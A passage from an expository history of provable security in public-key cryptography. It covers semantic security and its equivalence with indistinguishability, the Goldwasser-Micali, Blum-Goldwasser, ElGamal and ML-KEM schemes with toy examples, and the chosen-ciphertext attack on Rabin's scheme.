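The search never evaluates f, so the theorem can cover functions that no algorithm can compute. Dodis and Ruhl found a shorter proof that gives up this generality. Their test draws two messages, runs the program on an encryption of one of them, and compares the answer with f of each. If the answer matches exactly one, the test picks that message, and otherwise it tosses a coin. The program's answer matches f of the encrypted message with probability at least p + ε and f of the other message with probability at most p, so the test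 is right with probability at least ½ + ε/2. The test must be able to check values of f, so the proof works only for their restricted definition.

Dodis and Ruhl wrote that the original proof shrinks an advantage of n⁻ᶜ to n⁻²ᶜ, but this doesn't match the 1984 theorem. The advantage would shrink that much if the message-finder drew a single pair and used it, but it avoids this loss by searching.

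### From semantic security to indistinguishability

For the converse, suppose an adversary can distinguish the encryptions of two messages. Semantic security has to hold for every distribution of messages, including the one that gives each of these two probability ½. Let f(m) be the message itself. Nobody can guess it correctly more than half the time without the ciphertext, but the adversary can do better by running her test on the ciphertext, so the scheme isn't semantically secure.

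With "sell" and 0000, for example, the test above is right 60% of the time. The company never sends 0000, but that doesn't matter, because under the definition a scheme's designer can't assume anything about what people will send.

Which functions the definition covers makes little difference, because the proof of the converse only requires the scheme to hide which of two equally likely messages was encrypted. A scheme that hides this for every such pair has indistinguishable encryptions, so by the first proof it also hides every other function of the message.

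### Who proved which direction

Theorem 5.2 of the 1984 paper states that every polynomially secure public-key cryptosystem is semantically secure. Goldwasser and Micali didn't state or prove the converse there.

The converse comes from work by Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan. In his MIT master's thesis under Micali, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), Sloan set out to show that both definitions are also equivalent to Yao's. He proved three of the four implications he needed and referred readers to the 1984 paper for the fourth, that indistinguishability implies semantic security. The journal version is *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1988).

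In *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge* (1993), Goldreich divides the credit the same way. But in their 2013 blog post *Psst—It's The Definition*, Lipton and Ken Regan credit Goldwasser and Micali with proving that a scheme is semantically secure "if and only if" it satisfies IND-CPA.

Accounts also differ on which direction is hard. Dodis and Ruhl wrote in their introduction that the converse was by far the most involved part of the earlier proof. But Sloan called it "quite simple" and proved it in a few lines, and Dodis and Ruhl later called it very easy. The proof they shortened was the 1984 one, so their introduction seems to have the two directions reversed.

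### Repairing the original definitions

The 1984 paper couldn't have proved the converse for its own definitions, because those definitions, read literally, aren't equivalent. Sloan found a counterexample. In the 1984 paper, the program that generates keys first gets a description of the messages that the user expects, so it can produce different ciphers for different users. Suppose it produces a good cipher for everyone, except that if a user's messages are uniformly random n-bit strings, that user's cipher sends the all-zeros and all-ones strings unencrypted.

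A message-finder can pick the all-zeros and all-ones strings and win every time. But a random n-bit message is one of them with probability only 2/2ⁿ, so an eavesdropper gains almost nothing on average, and the scheme is still semantically secure. The proof of the converse fails because it changes the message distribution to one containing only those two strings. Given that distribution, the key generator produces a good cipher and the leak disappears.

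Sloan fixed this by giving the key generator no information about the messages, so one cipher had to be secure for all of them. He pointed out that cryptographers had normally aimed for this, and that Goldwasser and Micali's scheme achieved it.

Sloan also distinguished two ways of using a public key. In one, Alice telephones Bob to say she has a message for him, and he then generates a key and reads it out to her. She chose the message before the key existed, so it can't depend on the key. In the other, she looks up Bob's key in a directory and can then choose a message that depends on it.

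A cipher that sends a message unencrypted only when it is identical to the public key is safe in the telephone case but unsafe in the directory case. The 1984 definitions mixed the two cases, because the message-finder saw the key before picking its two messages, while the message distribution in semantic security didn't depend on the key. Sloan therefore gave the directory version of semantic security an adversary who sees the key and then chooses the distribution. With this change, the two definitions are equivalent within each case, but the directory versions are not equivalent to the telephone versions.

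Sloan's proof of the converse for the telephone case uses circuits rather than ordinary programs because an attacker needs two particular messages to test for, and the pair may differ for every key length. A circuit for one length can have its pair built in, but an ordinary program has to work for every length and can't store infinitely many pairs.

Goldreich proved both directions for ordinary programs. He required only that it be infeasible to find two messages whose encryptions can be told apart, and he gave the attacker the pair as prior knowledge. In a simplified version of his construction, the sender tosses a coin and encrypts its value followed by two messages, x and y, with x first on heads and y first on tails. The attacker knows x and y but not their order, and she has to guess the coin. If she can tell an encryption of x from an encryption of y, she can test the part of the ciphertext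 that encrypts the last message and guess the coin correctly more than half the time.

This proof loses more of the advantage than the one for circuits. If an efficient program has probability 1/nᶜ of finding a pair with a gap of 1/nᶜ, the attacker guesses the coin with probability a little over ½ + 1/(8n²ᶜ), which is still a non-negligible advantage. Goldreich conceded that security against ordinary programs may be weaker than security against circuits, but thought the difference did not matter because real attackers and the inputs they work on all come from efficient programs.

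### From one message to many

The indistinguishability game involves a single ciphertext, but people use the same public key many times. Reuse could leak information, as it does in textbook RSA, which reveals when a sender repeats a message. However, any public-key scheme that is secure in this game for one message is also secure for many.

Suppose an eavesdropper wants to know whether the broker's orders for three days were "hold, hold, hold" or "sell, buy, sell". She has a program that outputs 1 for 50% of encryptions of the first list and for 62% of encryptions of the second, a gap of 12 points. The proof changes the first list into the second one message at a time:

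| Encrypted messages | Program outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| hold, hold, hold | 50% |
| sell, hold, hold | 52% |
| sell, buy, hold | 59% |
| sell, buy, sell | 62% |

The three steps add up to 12 points, so at least one must be 4 points or more. Here the second step is 7 points, and it changes only one ciphertext, from "hold" to "buy". The eavesdropper can therefore play the one-message game with "hold" and "buy". When she gets the ciphertext, she puts it in the middle, encrypts "sell" for the first place and "hold" for the last, and runs the program on all three. This gives her a gap of 7 points. If she doesn't know which step is the largest, she can pick one at random and get 4 points on average.

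Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument, after the mixed lists in the middle. With q messages, a gap of ε between the two lists implies a gap of at least ε/q for some single message. So if no efficient adversary can get a gap of more than δ with one message, none can get more than qδ with q messages. If q is polynomial and δ is negligible, qδ is also negligible. For example, if δ is 2⁻⁴⁰ and a company sends 2²⁰ messages (about a million), the bound is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The actual gap may be much smaller, since the proof gives only an upper bound.

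The eavesdropper has to make the other ciphertexts herself, which she can do because the key is public. With a shared-key cipher she can't, and the result can fail. The one-time pad is perfectly secret for one message, but if someone uses the same pad twice, combining the two ciphertexts cancels the pad and reveals how the messages differ.

The argument also extends to many recipients with different keys, because the eavesdropper can generate the other recipients' keys. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali proved in *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting* that security for a single user implies security for many, even when the messages are related, which rules out attacks like Håstad's on RSA. The argument takes one step for each message each user receives, so a million users with a thousand messages each weaken the bound by a factor of a billion.

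### Yao's definition, and what the agreement is worth

Yao's definition looks very different from the other two. Under it, a scheme is secure if having the ciphertexts doesn't let Alice send Bob a batch of messages in fewer bits.

Sloan credited Rackoff with the proof that security in this sense implies indistinguishability. Suppose each message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Bob has a test that identifies a message from its ciphertext 60% of the time. If Bob has the ciphertexts, Alice can send him 1,000 messages using 999 bits instead of 1,000. For each message after the first, she tells him whether it is the same as the one before. If the first four are 1, 0, 0, 1, she sends "different, same, different", and Bob knows that they are either 1001 or 0110.

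Bob runs his test on all 1,000 ciphertexts and chooses whichever of the two possible sequences agrees with more of the results. By the bound Sloan used, Bob is wrong with probability at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A scheme that fails the indistinguishability game therefore also fails Yao's definition, because Alice can send one bit fewer when Bob has the ciphertexts.

The other direction uses a hybrid argument. Suppose the ciphertexts save Alice some bits. We can replace them one at a time with encryptions of a single unrelated message. After the last replacement, the saving must be gone, since Alice and Bob could have agreed on those ciphertexts in advance. So at some step either Alice's hint gets noticeably longer or Bob makes noticeably more mistakes, and that difference distinguishes an encryption of the original message from an encryption of the unrelated one.

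Sloan argued that the agreement of the three definitions is evidence that they capture the right notion of security. Yao's definition makes this fairly convincing, because he started from information theory and measured something different from the other two. The evidence would be stronger if the original definitions had agreed without changes, but the changes were small and had good reasons behind them apart from making the proofs work.

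The agreement between the three definitions isn't evidence about the assumptions they share. In each of them, the adversary has limited computing power and only listens. Sloan said explicitly that the adversary can't alter messages or send her own. Goldwasser and Micali had already warned in 1984 that eavesdropping isn't the only possible attack. With Po Tong, they had shown that in Diffie and Hellman's model, an adversary who is also a user can break the system's security by communicating with other users.

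Even a listener may get a ciphertext that the definitions don't cover. Suppose Bob encrypts a backup of his computer with his own public key, forgetting that the disk contains his secret key. The directory versions cover only messages that someone could efficiently work out from the public key, which should exclude the secret key. Sloan noted that in every public-key system then known, an encryption of the secret key could conceivably reveal the key.

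## Building a scheme that meets the definition, and its cost

Goldwasser and Micali started with the smallest possible message, one bit. In their 1984 paper, they credit Gilles Brassard with asking how to send a single bit securely in a public-key system. Suppose Bob wants to send Alice a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, without any eavesdropper being able to guess it correctly 51% of the time. Encrypting the bit with textbook RSA would reveal it, because 0 and 1 both encrypt to themselves.

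### Hiding a bit inside a number

If Bob hides his bit in a large random number x and encrypts x with Alice's trapdoor function, the result might still reveal the bit. This is true whether he puts the bit at an agreed position or, as Donald Johnson proposed, at a random position recorded in x.

Johnson's 100-bit number leaves 93 possible places for the message. If the function reveals the recorded position and one of those 93 bits, the eavesdropper can read the message one time in 93. Otherwise she guesses at random, so overall she is right with probability 1/93 + ½ × 92/93, or 50.54%. That is just within Bob's limit, but if the function reveals two of the 93 bits, she is right 51.08% of the time. A function can reveal many more than two of these bits and still be hard to invert.

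Bob could also encode his bit in the whole number, for instance by making the count of 1s in x odd or even, but the function might reveal that too.

### A question that only the key's owner can answer

Goldwasser and Micali replaced the trapdoor function with what they called an unapproximable trapdoor predicate. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of a number, and theirs has to meet four conditions:

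- Anyone can pick a random number that has the property, or a random number that lacks it.
- Anyone who knows the trapdoor can test whether a given number has it.
- Without the trapdoor, no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than guessing.
- A user can efficiently generate a random key together with its trapdoor.

Without the last condition, users might be able to generate only a few of the possible keys. An eavesdropper could then run the key generator herself until it produced Alice's public key, along with its trapdoor.

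To send a 1, Bob picks a random number with the property as the ciphertext, and to send a 0 he picks one without it. In a footnote to the 1982 paper, Goldwasser and Micali insisted that this is completely different from adding random bits to a message. With padding, Bob still depends on whatever the trapdoor function happens to hide. In their scheme, learning the bit means telling whether the number has the property, which is assumed to be hard.

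### The Goldwasser-Micali scheme

Their example of such a property is being a non-square modulo n, among the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1. The scheme works like this:

1. Alice picks two large primes p and q, and computes n = pq. She also finds a non-square y with symbol +1. Because she knows the primes, she can do this by combining a non-square modulo p with a non-square modulo q.
2. She publishes n and y, and keeps p and q secret.
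3. For each bit of his message, Bob picks a new random number x that shares no factor with n. He sends x² mod n for a 0 and yx² mod n for a 1.
4. Alice tests whether each number she receives is a square. Squares are 0s and non-squares are 1s.

With the toy key n = 77 and y = 6, three choices of x give these ciphertexts:

| Random x | To send 0: x² mod 77 | To send 1: 6x² mod 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 61 |
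| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 54 |

If Bob uses these values of x in order, he sends the message 101 as 61, 4, 54. To decrypt 61, Alice divides by 7 and gets remainder 5. Then 5³ = 125 leaves remainder 6, which is −1 modulo 7, so 61 is a non-square and the bit is 1. For 4, 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 1, so the bit is 0. She needs only one of her two primes, because a number with symbol +1 is either a square modulo both or a non-square modulo both.

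Alice must choose a y with symbol +1. If she published 3, which has symbol −1, every encrypted 1 would also have symbol −1, and an eavesdropper could read the whole message without factoring anything.

The attack that breaks textbook RSA now fails. An eavesdropper who intercepts 61 and suspects a 1 can encrypt a 1 herself, but she will probably get 24 or 54 or some other non-square, and she learns nothing from the mismatch. She would sometimes get a match in the toy scheme, where each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts, but practically never with a 2,048-bit modulus, where each bit has about 2²⁰⁴⁶.

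Anyone can also turn a ciphertext into a new encryption of the same bit by multiplying it by a random square. For example, 61 × 4 leaves remainder 13, which is another encryption of 1. Luby, Micali and Rackoff used this in a protocol that lets two people exchange secret bits fairly.

### The proof

Sako (2005), in *Goldwasser-Micali Encryption Scheme*, calls this the first scheme to achieve semantic security. The proof shows that the scheme satisfies the indistinguishability definition, and semantic security then follows from the equivalence theorem. The proof is a hybrid argument, like the one for many messages, but it changes one bit at each step.

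Suppose a message-finder has found two messages, 0110 and 1011, that some line-tapper can tell apart. The line-tapper outputs 1 for 40% of encryptions of 0110 and for 55% of encryptions of 1011. The proof walks from one to the other by changing one bit at a time:

| Message | Line-tapper outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0110 | 40% |
| 1110 | 43% |
| 1010 | 52% |
| 1011 | 55% |

An attacker can estimate these percentages by encrypting each message many times with the public key. The total gap is 15 points over three steps, so at least one step must account for 5 points or more. The largest step is 9 points, between 1110 and 1010, which differ only in the second bit.

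The attacker now gets a random number q with symbol +1 and must decide whether it is a square. She puts q in the second place and encryptions of 1, 1 and 0 in the first, third and fourth. The result encrypts 1010 if q is a square and 1110 if it isn't. She runs the line-tapper on the result and answers "square" if it outputs 1. She is right 52% of the time for squares and 57% for non-squares, or 54.5% overall.

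The random self-reduction turns that slight edge into near certainty for every number with symbol +1, which contradicts the quadratic residuosity assumption. In the 1982 version, Goldwasser and Micali combined the two steps. Their attacker repeatedly fills the open place with q times a fresh random square, then checks which of the two percentages she gets.

For messages of l bits and a gap of ε, some step has a gap of at least ε/l, so the attacker's advantage on squares is at least ε/(2l). (The general theorem in the 1984 paper gives ε/(5l) because it also covers predicates whose two answers aren't equally common.) If ε isn't negligible and l is polynomial in k, the advantage isn't negligible either, but it can be very small. With a 128-bit message and a gap of 1%, the guaranteed advantage is 0.004%, and by Hoeffding's inequality the attacker would have to run the line-tapper about 7 billion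 times for each estimate.

The converse is easy to see, since anyone who can recognise squares can read the messages. Breaking the scheme is therefore exactly as hard as the residuosity problem.

### What it costs

The scheme encrypts each bit of the message as a separate number modulo n. With a 2,048-bit modulus, each bit takes up 256 bytes, so a 128-bit session key becomes 32 kilobytes and a one-megabyte file becomes about 2 gigabytes. Textbook RSA would send the same session key as one 256-byte number.

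Ciphertexts must be longer than their messages, as Menezes and colleagues point out, because each message needs many possible ciphertexts. But the definition doesn't require them to be 2,048 times longer.

Encrypting l bits takes on the order of l × k² steps, and decrypting them takes on the order of l × k³. Encrypting a 0 takes one multiplication modulo n, and encrypting a 1 takes two, so a 128-bit key takes about 192, compared with 17 for RSA with the exponent 65,537. The slowdown is greater for the recipient, Alice. RSA decryption takes on the order of k³ steps for the whole key, but here she needs that many for each of the 128 bits.

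### Basing it on factoring

In 1982 Goldwasser, Micali and Po Tong proposed a different predicate, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring rather than of recognising squares. Galil, Haber and Yung describe it in *Symmetric Public-Key Encryption* (1986). The modulus N = pq has a special form, and x is a number below N/2 with Jacobi symbol +1. The function f squares x modulo N and, if the result is above N/2, subtracts it from N. The hidden bit is the last bit of x. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr, who had settled the same question for RSA, proved that guessing this bit from f(x) is as hard as factoring N.

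If Bob encrypts bit by bit, this method is no more compact than using squares. But f always gives another number of the same kind, so he can keep applying it and get another hidden bit each time. From one random starting number, he gets a long string of bits that nobody can efficiently tell from random ones.

### Blum and Goldwasser's scheme

*An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* (Blum and Goldwasser, 1985) used such a string as a one-time pad. Bob combines the string with his message and sends the result, along with the last number in the sequence. Alice knows the factors, so she can take square roots to work back to the start of the sequence and rebuild the pad.

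The version that Menezes and colleagues give works with n = 77. Bob picks 2 as his random number and squares it to get the seed, 4. He keeps squaring modulo 77 and takes the last two binary digits of each result:

- 4² = 16, which is 10000 in binary and gives 00.
- 16² leaves remainder 25, which is 11001 in binary and gives 01.
- 25² leaves remainder 9, which he sends to Alice.

His pad is 0001. To encrypt 1011, he flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1, which gives 1010. He sends 1010 and 9.

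Alice could work backwards one step at a time. The square root of 9 that is itself a square is 25, and the same step from 25 gives 16, and so on to the seed. Going straight to the seed is faster for a long message and takes one exponentiation for each prime. She computes 9² modulo 7 and 9⁷ modulo 11. Both give 4, so the seed is 4. She then squares it repeatedly, as Bob did, to rebuild the pad and recover 1011.

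The eavesdropper sees 9 but can't take its square root. Reyzin explains in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that if factoring is hard for moduli of this kind, nobody can efficiently predict the last bit of a square r from r² mod n, which makes the scheme secure. Benny Chor and Goldreich extended the result to about the last log k bits, so Bob can take more than one bit per squaring.

This almost eliminates the expansion. A message of l bits becomes l + k bits, where k is now the length of the modulus. At 2,048 bits, a 128-bit session key takes 272 bytes instead of 32 kilobytes, and a one-megabyte file grows by 256 bytes. Each squaring encrypts 10 bits, so the session key needs about 15 multiplications instead of 192.

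Menezes and colleagues compared the Blum-Goldwasser scheme with RSA. With a random exponent, RSA encrypts two thirds of a bit per multiplication, which makes its encryption about 15 times slower than Blum-Goldwasser's. With e = 3, RSA encryption is faster. Blum-Goldwasser decryption is slightly slower than RSA's for messages shorter than the modulus and faster for longer ones.

### ElGamal

Blum and Goldwasser presented their scheme at the CRYPTO '84 conference, where Taher ElGamal presented another randomised scheme that uses powers modulo a prime. Alice picks a secret exponent a and publishes a prime p, a base g and gᵃ mod p. To send a message m, Bob picks a random exponent r and sends two numbers, gʳ and m × (gᵃ)ʳ, both modulo p. Alice raises the first number to the power a, which gives (gᵃ)ʳ, and divides the second number by that to recover m.

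For example, let p = 23, g = 2 and a = 3, so Alice publishes 2³ = 8. To send 3, Bob picks r = 4. He computes 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. He then sends 16 and 3 × 2 = 6. Alice computes 16³, which also leaves remainder 2, and divides 6 by 2 to get 3. Bob has to pick a new r for each message. If he reuses one, dividing the second number of one ciphertext by the second number of the other gives the ratio of the two messages.

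The ciphertext is only twice as long as the message. But ElGamal (1985), in *A Public Key Cryptosystem and a Signature Scheme Based on Discrete Logarithms*, claimed just that the scheme's security relies on the difficulty of finding exponents, and that difficulty doesn't give semantic security. The basic version has the same leak that Lipton found in mental poker.

For example, suppose g is 5, whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo 23. With a = 3 and r = 4, Alice publishes 10, and Bob encrypts 3 as the pair (4, 8). The eavesdropper sees that 4 is a square, so r must be even, and therefore (gᵃ)ʳ is a square. Since 8 is also a square, the message must be a square. If Bob had sent 5 instead, the second number would have been 21, which is not a square. So if 3 means "yes" and 5 means "no", the eavesdropper can read the answer, even though Bob encrypted it with fresh randomness.

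Using only squares fixes the problem. The earlier example therefore uses g = 2, whose powers are exactly the 11 squares modulo 23, and the message 3, which is one of those squares. The security proof then needs a stronger assumption than ElGamal's. *The ElGamal Cryptosystem*, a university course text, calls this the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption: given g, gᵃ and gʳ, an efficient adversary can't tell gᵃʳ from a random power of g.

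The proof is short. Suppose an adversary wins the indistinguishability game against ElGamal 60% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a number Z is gᵃʳ or random can toss a coin to choose one of the adversary's two messages and multiply it by Z. If Z is gᵃʳ, the result is a genuine encryption, and the adversary guesses the coin correctly 60% of the time. If Z is random, the result is equally likely to be any power of g, so the adversary is right exactly half the time. This difference in success rate distinguishes gᵃʳ from a random number. Yiannis Tsiounis and Moti Yung published a proof of ElGamal's semantic security under this assumption in 1998, thirteen years after the scheme was published.

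### Why adoption was slow

Inefficiency is a good explanation for why nobody encrypted files with the original scheme, but it doesn't explain much after 1984, when Blum and Goldwasser had a provably secure scheme about as fast and compact as RSA.

According to Menezes and colleagues, RSA was still the most widely used public-key system in 1996, and the Blum-Goldwasser scheme had received little practical attention. They blamed the scheme's weakness against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the adversary can get some ciphertexts decrypted. Blum and Goldwasser had admitted this weakness.

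Many people who might have used the scheme also don't seem to have known about it. In July 1994 a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for cryptography enthusiasts, posted a design for a new cipher. In *Probabilistic encryption works!*, rishab (1994) congratulated the poster on describing the Blum-Goldwasser scheme, which had been published ten years earlier. This is only one anecdote, but the list's members followed the subject closely.

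I think the main reason was probably that RSA users had a cheaper option.

Developers could add random padding to the software they already had, and this blocked every attack they knew of. A security proof would have added protection only against attacks that nobody had yet found. In 1998, Bleichenbacher published an attack on the PKCS #1 padding. Version 2.0 of the standard came out the same year and recommended OAEP, which had a security proof, for new applications. This was sixteen years after Goldwasser and Micali's conference paper.

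### ML-KEM

When the US standards agency NIST chose replacements for RSA that should resist quantum computers, it judged the candidates' security partly by their provable reductions, according to *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a chapter of the same course text. In August 2024, NIST published ML-KEM, a method for two parties to establish a shared key. NIST's *FIPS 203* relates ML-KEM's security to the Module Learning with Errors problem, which is roughly to solve a large system of linear equations with a small random error added to each.

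ML-KEM delivers a 32-byte key. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-KEM* lists ciphertexts of 768, 1,088 or 1,568 bytes, depending on the security level. The table compares this with what the older schemes would need to send a key of that size, using 2,048-bit numbers:

| Scheme | Hardness assumption | Bytes sent for a 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser-Micali | recognising squares modulo n | 65,536 |
| Blum-Goldwasser | factoring | 288 |
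| ElGamal, using only squares | decisional Diffie-Hellman | 512 |
| ML-KEM | Module Learning with Errors | 768 to 1,568 |

ML-KEM's ciphertexts are larger than those of Blum-Goldwasser or ElGamal, but a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the other two schemes. In March 2026, before Anthropic's lattice result, an evaluation for CRYPTREC (2026), the Japanese government's cryptography review project, found ML-KEM faster than traditional schemes and suitable for wide deployment. According to the evaluation, ML-KEM's larger keys and ciphertexts could still be a problem for devices with little memory.

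## Choosing the attack model: Rabin's scheme and chosen ciphertexts

In all the definitions so far, the adversary only listens. But anyone who publishes a key will get messages from strangers and will usually react to them, so an attacker can send her own messages and watch what happens. Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme shows how much this can matter, because the proof of its security also shows how to break it with this kind of attack.

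### Squaring the message

It might be possible to break RSA without factoring. Rabin wanted a function without that uncertainty, and in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) he used x(x + b) mod n, where b is part of the public key. Goldwasser and Micali described a simpler version, in which the sender squares the message modulo n.

This is like RSA with an exponent of 2, which RSA doesn't allow because 2 always shares a factor with φ(n). As a result, four messages usually have the same ciphertext. For example, with n = 77, the message 10 encrypts to 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The messages 32, 45 and 67 also encrypt to 23.

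Alice knows the factors, so she can find all four roots of 23. Modulo 7, 23 equals 2, whose roots are 3 and 4. Modulo 11, it equals 1, whose roots are 1 and 10. Each of the four ways to pair a root modulo 7 with a root modulo 11 gives one root modulo 77. She then has to work out which one Bob meant. Goldwasser and Micali suggested that Bob also send the last 20 bits of his message or, if he wants to keep those secret, add 20 random bits to the end of the message and send those 20 bits instead.

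### Why square roots give the factors

Suppose someone has a program that finds a square root of any square modulo 77. She can use it to factor 77:

1. Pick a random number, such as 10, and square it to get 23.
2. Run the program on 23.
3. If it outputs 45, compute the greatest common divisor gcd(45 − 10, 77) = gcd(35, 77) = 7, which is a factor. An output of 32 works too, since gcd(32 − 10, 77) = 11.
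4. If it outputs 10 or 67, start again with a new number.

Step 3 works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so their difference, (45 − 10) × (45 + 10) = 35 × 55, is a multiple of 77. Neither 35 nor 55 is a multiple of 77, so one must be divisible by 7 and the other by 11. The output 67 doesn't help because it equals −10 modulo 77.

The program's only input is 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four roots she started with. Each try therefore succeeds with probability one half, and she needs two tries on average. Greatest common divisors are quick to compute even for huge numbers, so a fast way to take square roots modulo n would also be a fast way to factor n.

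The program doesn't have to work every time. If it finds roots for only one square in a thousand, she needs about 2,000 tries. Rabin considered this very important commercially because he worried that another function might be hard to invert in general but easy for 1% of messages, and that a forger could search that 1% for useful payment instructions. RSA doesn't have this problem either. An attacker who could decrypt 1% of RSA ciphertexts could decrypt any other ciphertext by multiplying it by encryptions of random numbers until the product fell in the 1%, then dividing the random number out of the answer.

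### Messages that aren't random numbers

Rabin's proof doesn't cover most real messages. It runs an eavesdropper's program on squares of random numbers, but the program might work only on squares of actual messages. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out in 1984 that such a program can't be used to factor n if the messages are sparse, meaning that a random number below n is practically never a message. The program finds nothing when given the square of a random number, and when given the square of a message it just returns the message you started with.

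For example, the square of a 128-bit session key is smaller than a 2,048-bit modulus, so an eavesdropper can read every key by taking an ordinary square root. Short messages in textbook RSA with e = 3 have the same weakness. Reading these keys doesn't help her factor n, because the factoring method gives her the square of a random number modulo n. The probability that such a square has a 128-bit root is only about 2⁻¹⁹¹⁸, so the method would almost never get an answer from her.

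Decrypting is therefore as hard as factoring only if the messages are dense, for instance if every number below n is equally likely. Semantic security avoids this problem because it has to hold for every distribution of messages.

### Using the proof as an attack

The factoring method needs someone who can take square roots modulo n, and Alice can. An attacker, Eve, squares 10 modulo 77 and sends Alice the result, 23, as a ciphertext. If Eve learns that Alice decrypted it as 32 or 45, she can factor 77 and read every message sent to Alice. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. In the textbook *Cryptography*, Douglas Stinson notes that it uses the same algorithm as the security proof, with the recipient's decryption in place of the program.

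Sending 20 extra bits to identify the right root slows the attack, because Eve has to guess the last 20 bits of a root she doesn't know, which takes about half a million attempts on average. But someone using a decryption program to factor n would have to make the same guess, so the proof becomes weaker by the same factor.

Alice might refuse to show strangers her decrypted messages but still sign documents for them. In Rabin's signature scheme, a signature is essentially a square root of the message, so a notary who signs whatever people bring in would give out square roots. Rabin saw this danger and had the signer add a random suffix of, say, 60 bits to each message and scramble the result before taking the root, so that Eve couldn't control which number's root Alice took.

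### Was the conflict unavoidable?

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest pointed out in *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (1984) that Rabin's fix also breaks the proof. A forger no longer has to take the root of a number that somebody else chose, so forging signatures no longer gives a way to factor n.

For a while, it seemed that every scheme would have this conflict. Williams (1980), in *A modification of the RSA public-key encryption procedure*, described a variant of RSA and showed that anyone who could break it could factor the modulus with little extra work. He also argued that such a proof always leads to an attack. A constructive proof that forgery is as hard as factoring gives a method for factoring the modulus n with the help of a forger. An attacker can factor n by following this method and asking the real signer for a signature whenever it requires a forged one. The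 same argument applies to encryption, with decryptions in place of signatures.

In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), the full version of their paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest wrote that Williams had been "misled by Rivest".

The argument assumes that the real signer can answer every request in the recipe. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest designed a scheme in which she can't, because the public key includes a random number r. The proof needs a forger who can work with values of r that the person trying to factor n chooses, but the real signer uses only her own r.

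For example, a simplified version that signs one bit uses two functions on the numbers below 77/2 that have Jacobi symbol +1. The function f₀ turns x into x² modulo 77, and f₁ turns x into 4x² modulo 77. Both subtract the result from 77 if it is above 77/2. To sign a 0, Alice reveals the number that f₀ turns into r, and to sign a 1, she reveals the number that f₁ turns into r.

If r = 13, her signature is 36 for a 0 and 4 for a 1. Anyone who has both signatures can factor 77. Doubling the 4 gives 8, which has the same square as 36 modulo 77, namely 64, and gcd(36 − 8, 77) = 7.

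In the proof, the person trying to factor 77 picks 36, computes r = 13 from it, and gives the forger r and 36, the signature for 0. If the forger can then produce 4, the signature for 1, the person can use it with 36 to factor 77. Eve can't do the same with Alice, because Alice has already chosen r and signs only one bit with it, so Eve gets 36 or 4 but not both. The full scheme uses two moduli and a branching tree of further random values, which lets Alice sign many messages.

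Williams's argument does hold for some schemes. In 2006, Paillier and Villar proved it in *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption* for encryption schemes whose public key is a single modulus. If a proof shows that recovering messages is as hard as factoring that modulus, and the proof uses the attacker only on that same modulus, then a chosen-ciphertext attack can find the secret key.

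If the proof also covers semantic security, Eve can find the key without decryptions, as long as somebody will tell her whether a given ciphertext encrypts a given message.

### Flipping an encrypted bit

The Goldwasser-Micali scheme doesn't have Rabin's problem, as far as anyone knows. Eve learns from decryptions which numbers are squares, but nobody has found a way to factor n from that. She can still use decryptions to read Bob's messages without the key.

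With the toy key n = 77 and y = 6, Bob encrypted the message 101 as 61, 4, 54. Eve multiplies each number by 6 modulo 77 and gets 58, 24, 16. Multiplying by y turns squares into non-squares and non-squares with symbol +1 into squares, so every bit flips, and Alice decrypts the new message as 010. If Eve sees that decryption, perhaps because Alice quotes it in a reply, she can flip the bits back to read Bob's message. Alice can't protect herself by refusing to decrypt Bob's ciphertext a second time, because none of Eve's three numbers appeared in it.

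A scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one ciphertext into another whose message is related to the first message in a known way. This can do harm even if Eve never sees a decryption. If Bob bids 5, which is 101 in binary, Eve can flip the first encrypted bit so that Alice receives a bid of 1. Eve ruins Bob's offer without knowing what he bid or what Alice will read.

The scheme's security proof is still correct, because semantic security doesn't cover attacks in which someone changes a ciphertext or gets another one decrypted.

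### Stronger definitions

The stronger definitions keep the indistinguishability game, in which the adversary has to work out which of two messages a target ciphertext encrypts. They also let her have other ciphertexts decrypted. The main difference between them is when she can do this:

| Definition | Decryptions before she gets the target | Decryptions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plaintext (IND-CPA) | none | none |
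| "Lunchtime" attack (1990), now IND-CCA1 | any ciphertext | none |
| Adaptive chosen ciphertext (1991), now IND-CCA2 | any ciphertext | any except the target |

The lunchtime definition comes from Naor and Yung's *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*. The name suggests someone who uses the decryption machine while its owner is at lunch. They thought the definition was relevant to systems in which people prove their identity by decrypting something. Rabin's scheme does not meet the definition, because Eve can find the key before she receives the target ciphertext.

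They also built the first public-key scheme that provably met a definition of this kind. The sender encrypts each message under two independent keys and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the two ciphertexts contain the same message without revealing anything else about it. Either secret key is enough to decrypt. In the security proof, someone trying to break one key can therefore use the other to answer the adversary's decryption requests. Eve can't use the security proof to attack Alice, because she would need a secret key that only Alice has.

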